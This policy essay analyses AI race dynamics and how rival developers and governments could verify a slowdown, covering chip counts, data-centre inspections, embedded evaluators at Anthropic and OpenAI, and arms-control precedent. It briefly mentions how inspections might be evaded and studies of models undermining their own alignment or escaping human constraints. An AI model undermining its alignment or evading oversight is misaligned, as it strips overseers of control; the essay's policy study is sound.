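*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety rival teams would sacrifice to win an AI race. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team whose capability minus s is highest wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

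If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), or full safety if that comes to more than 1. With two teams, μ at 1 and maximum enmity, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Halving the enmity reduces it to zero, while having five teams at maximum enmity raises it to 80 per cent. As in the simple game, rational teams can produce a terrible result, but hostility matters more here because it determines how careless they are.

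The chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent if the two teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts its safety precautions to stay ahead. Fudenberg and Koh seem to find the opposite in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where hidden internal models make pacing harder because a cheat can build up a bigger lead before anyone notices.

Armstrong and colleagues' model differs in that its teams race once and can't react to cheating. Rivals with an agreement need to know whether the other side is keeping it, but it may be safer if they don't know exactly how close the other side is to winning. Even prompt detection can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first, as in *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops can't start again.

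### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

The simplest way to verify a slowdown would be to count chips. Factories could register every advanced chip by serial number, owners could report where each one went, and inspectors could visit a random sample. The number of chips multiplied by their speed and running time limits how large a model a developer could have trained, so an agreement could cap model size.

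The count would not have to be perfect. Suppose a frontier training run takes 100,000 chips three months. A country that hid 5,000 of them would need five years for the same run, and by then the model would be badly out of date. But better training methods would weaken this protection. If they halved the computing needed each year, then after three years the hidden chips could do the same run in seven and a half months. The count would also miss chips a country makes in undeclared factories, and American restrictions on chip sales give China a stronger reason to build its own factories.

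A chip count also can't show what the chips are doing, so inspectors would have to enter the data centres. The largest centres are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a city, and satellites can photograph their buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. Inside, inspectors could compare the developer's records with power use and network traffic, or repeat a small part of a declared training run to see whether they get the same result.

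That would work best for the long training runs of a few years ago. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers, which looks a lot like serving customers. Inspectors could tell the two apart by examining the code and data, but companies would fear losing trade secrets and governments would fear spies. A developer might also accept inspectors at its commercial data centres while the army trained a model elsewhere.

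### Evaluators inside the companies

Resident evaluators, the first step in Amodei's plan, could see things a chip count misses, such as how a company trains its models and whether it follows its own rules. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because it happened much earlier in development.

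Anthropic went further than OpenAI in autumn 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive employee-level access. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the six evaluators have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

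METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows how this can go wrong. The study began on 12 August, before those terms, and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR says Anthropic could redact anything in the study's report that wasn't public. Anthropic redacted heavily on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers speed up.

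A British parliamentary committee asked for the full version. In a letter of 4 December, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused but acknowledged that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Liam Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day, asking to see it in confidence by 11 December. He wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that developers put competition before public safety.

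Anthropic's reason has some merit, because publishing the evidence could speed up the race if it would help rivals. But that reason applies much less to a committee that offers to keep the evidence secret. An agreement between rivals would need some trusted body to see such evidence. If Anthropic won't show it to a friendly parliament, it is hard to imagine an American developer showing it to inspectors whom China also trusts.

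OpenAI chose four assessors, which it named on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Two of them described their terms:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, to find out whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says it may explain publicly what limits OpenAI put on its work.
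- Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

This is less than the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes safety researcher Sydney Von Arx, who says only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team has to tell OpenAI before any substantial conversation. That would discourage the employees an evaluator most needs to hear from. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) is glad OpenAI did this voluntarily but says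 it doesn't meet Altman's promise.

There are also doubts about the evaluators. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw its access, and some METR employees have close social ties to people at AI companies. METR discloses those ties, and its published criticism of Anthropic's risk report suggests that they don't prevent it from criticizing the company, but a rival in Beijing would want stronger evidence.

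Besides, these evaluators mostly check whether a company's AI is safe, not how fast its rivals are advancing. METR's presence at Anthropic can reassure OpenAI a little, but neither company learns anything from it about Moonshot. The odds in the race game would change only if the leading developers on both sides had evaluators whom the other side believed.

### Where governments stand

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, made the most concrete proposal of the autumn. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that nations should agree to always keep humans in control of AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) from the Prime Minister's Office. He wants the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to adopt a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*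 (2026) reports that the compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting, independent safety checks and AI that serves beneficial purposes.

Burnham gave a reason similar to Amodei's, that self-improving AI had "come a lot closer in recent months" (CNA, *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he had already offered Britain as an honest broker in September. Britain is a more plausible broker than either of the main contenders, although it is an American ally and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

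None of the compact's four parts limits how fast AI is developed. Incident reports and independent checks could make such a limit possible later by giving rivals some practice in sharing bad news. But G20 agreements require consensus and carry no penalties, and President Trump opposes slowing down, so the compact may have to stay vague to get his signature.

China has shown more concern about losing control of AI than people who argue for racing usually assume. On 3 November its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The same month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), which warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints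 and that an intelligence explosion could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

In the game's terms, the essay is evidence that influential people in China think L is large. An American sceptic could answer that China is behind and would like the leader to slow down. That suspicion is fair, but the party uses *Qiushi* mainly to instruct its own officials, so it is an unlikely place to try to deceive Washington. Neither the essay nor the planned law commits China to slowing down, and safety standards could make Chinese models more reliable without slowing their developers.

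At a July assembly near Rome on AI and nuclear war, Nobel laureates and other public figures had asked for global safeguards. More than 200 people attended, including Maria Ressa. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity* (Dumont, 2026), most participants wanted the safeguards in place before abuses became impossible to control. The physicist Karen Hallberg was especially worried about algorithms that interpret satellite images or military situations for people who command nuclear weapons. A ban on that use would be much narrower than a slowdown and probably easier to agree on, since no country gains much from a false alarm.

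Hallberg is president of the Pugwash Conferences, which brought American and Soviet scientists together during the Cold War to discuss how to control nuclear weapons. Their governments distrusted each other at least as much as the American and Chinese governments do now.

### A precedent from arms control

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors beside one in Utah. They could check any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, so the two governments didn't have to trust each other first. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States left after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

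Those inspectors are the closest precedent for resident evaluators, but they had two advantages. A missile is much harder to smuggle out than a model's weights, which fit on a few hard drives. The inspectors also worked for the rival government under a treaty, so the factory's managers could not simply end their access or edit their reports.

Harari has pointed to a deeper difference between AI and nuclear war: AI promises large benefits. Neither country had to give up a medicine or an industry when it gave up its missiles. In the race game, a larger prize for racing alone makes cooperation harder. If the prize were 3.5 instead of 5, mutual slowing would be stable whenever L was above 2.5, but if it were 9, L would have to be above 30.

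Whether rivals slow down together depends on how much more each would gain by racing alone. They could narrow that gap by sharing medical discoveries, or by putting more of their computing power into the AI they already have, as Harari wants. AI's promised benefits make it harder to give up than a missile, but they also give rivals more to offer each other than missile negotiators had.

Time may be the greater obstacle. The missile talks began in 1981, collapsed in 1983 and took six years to produce a treaty, about weapons that hardly changed in that time. At METR's November rate, the time horizon of AI models would double 20 times in six years. That pace is unlikely to last, but an agreement that limited particular models would still be out of date long before anyone signed it. Negotiators would do better to settle early who may inspect what, and let the inspectors revise the limits.
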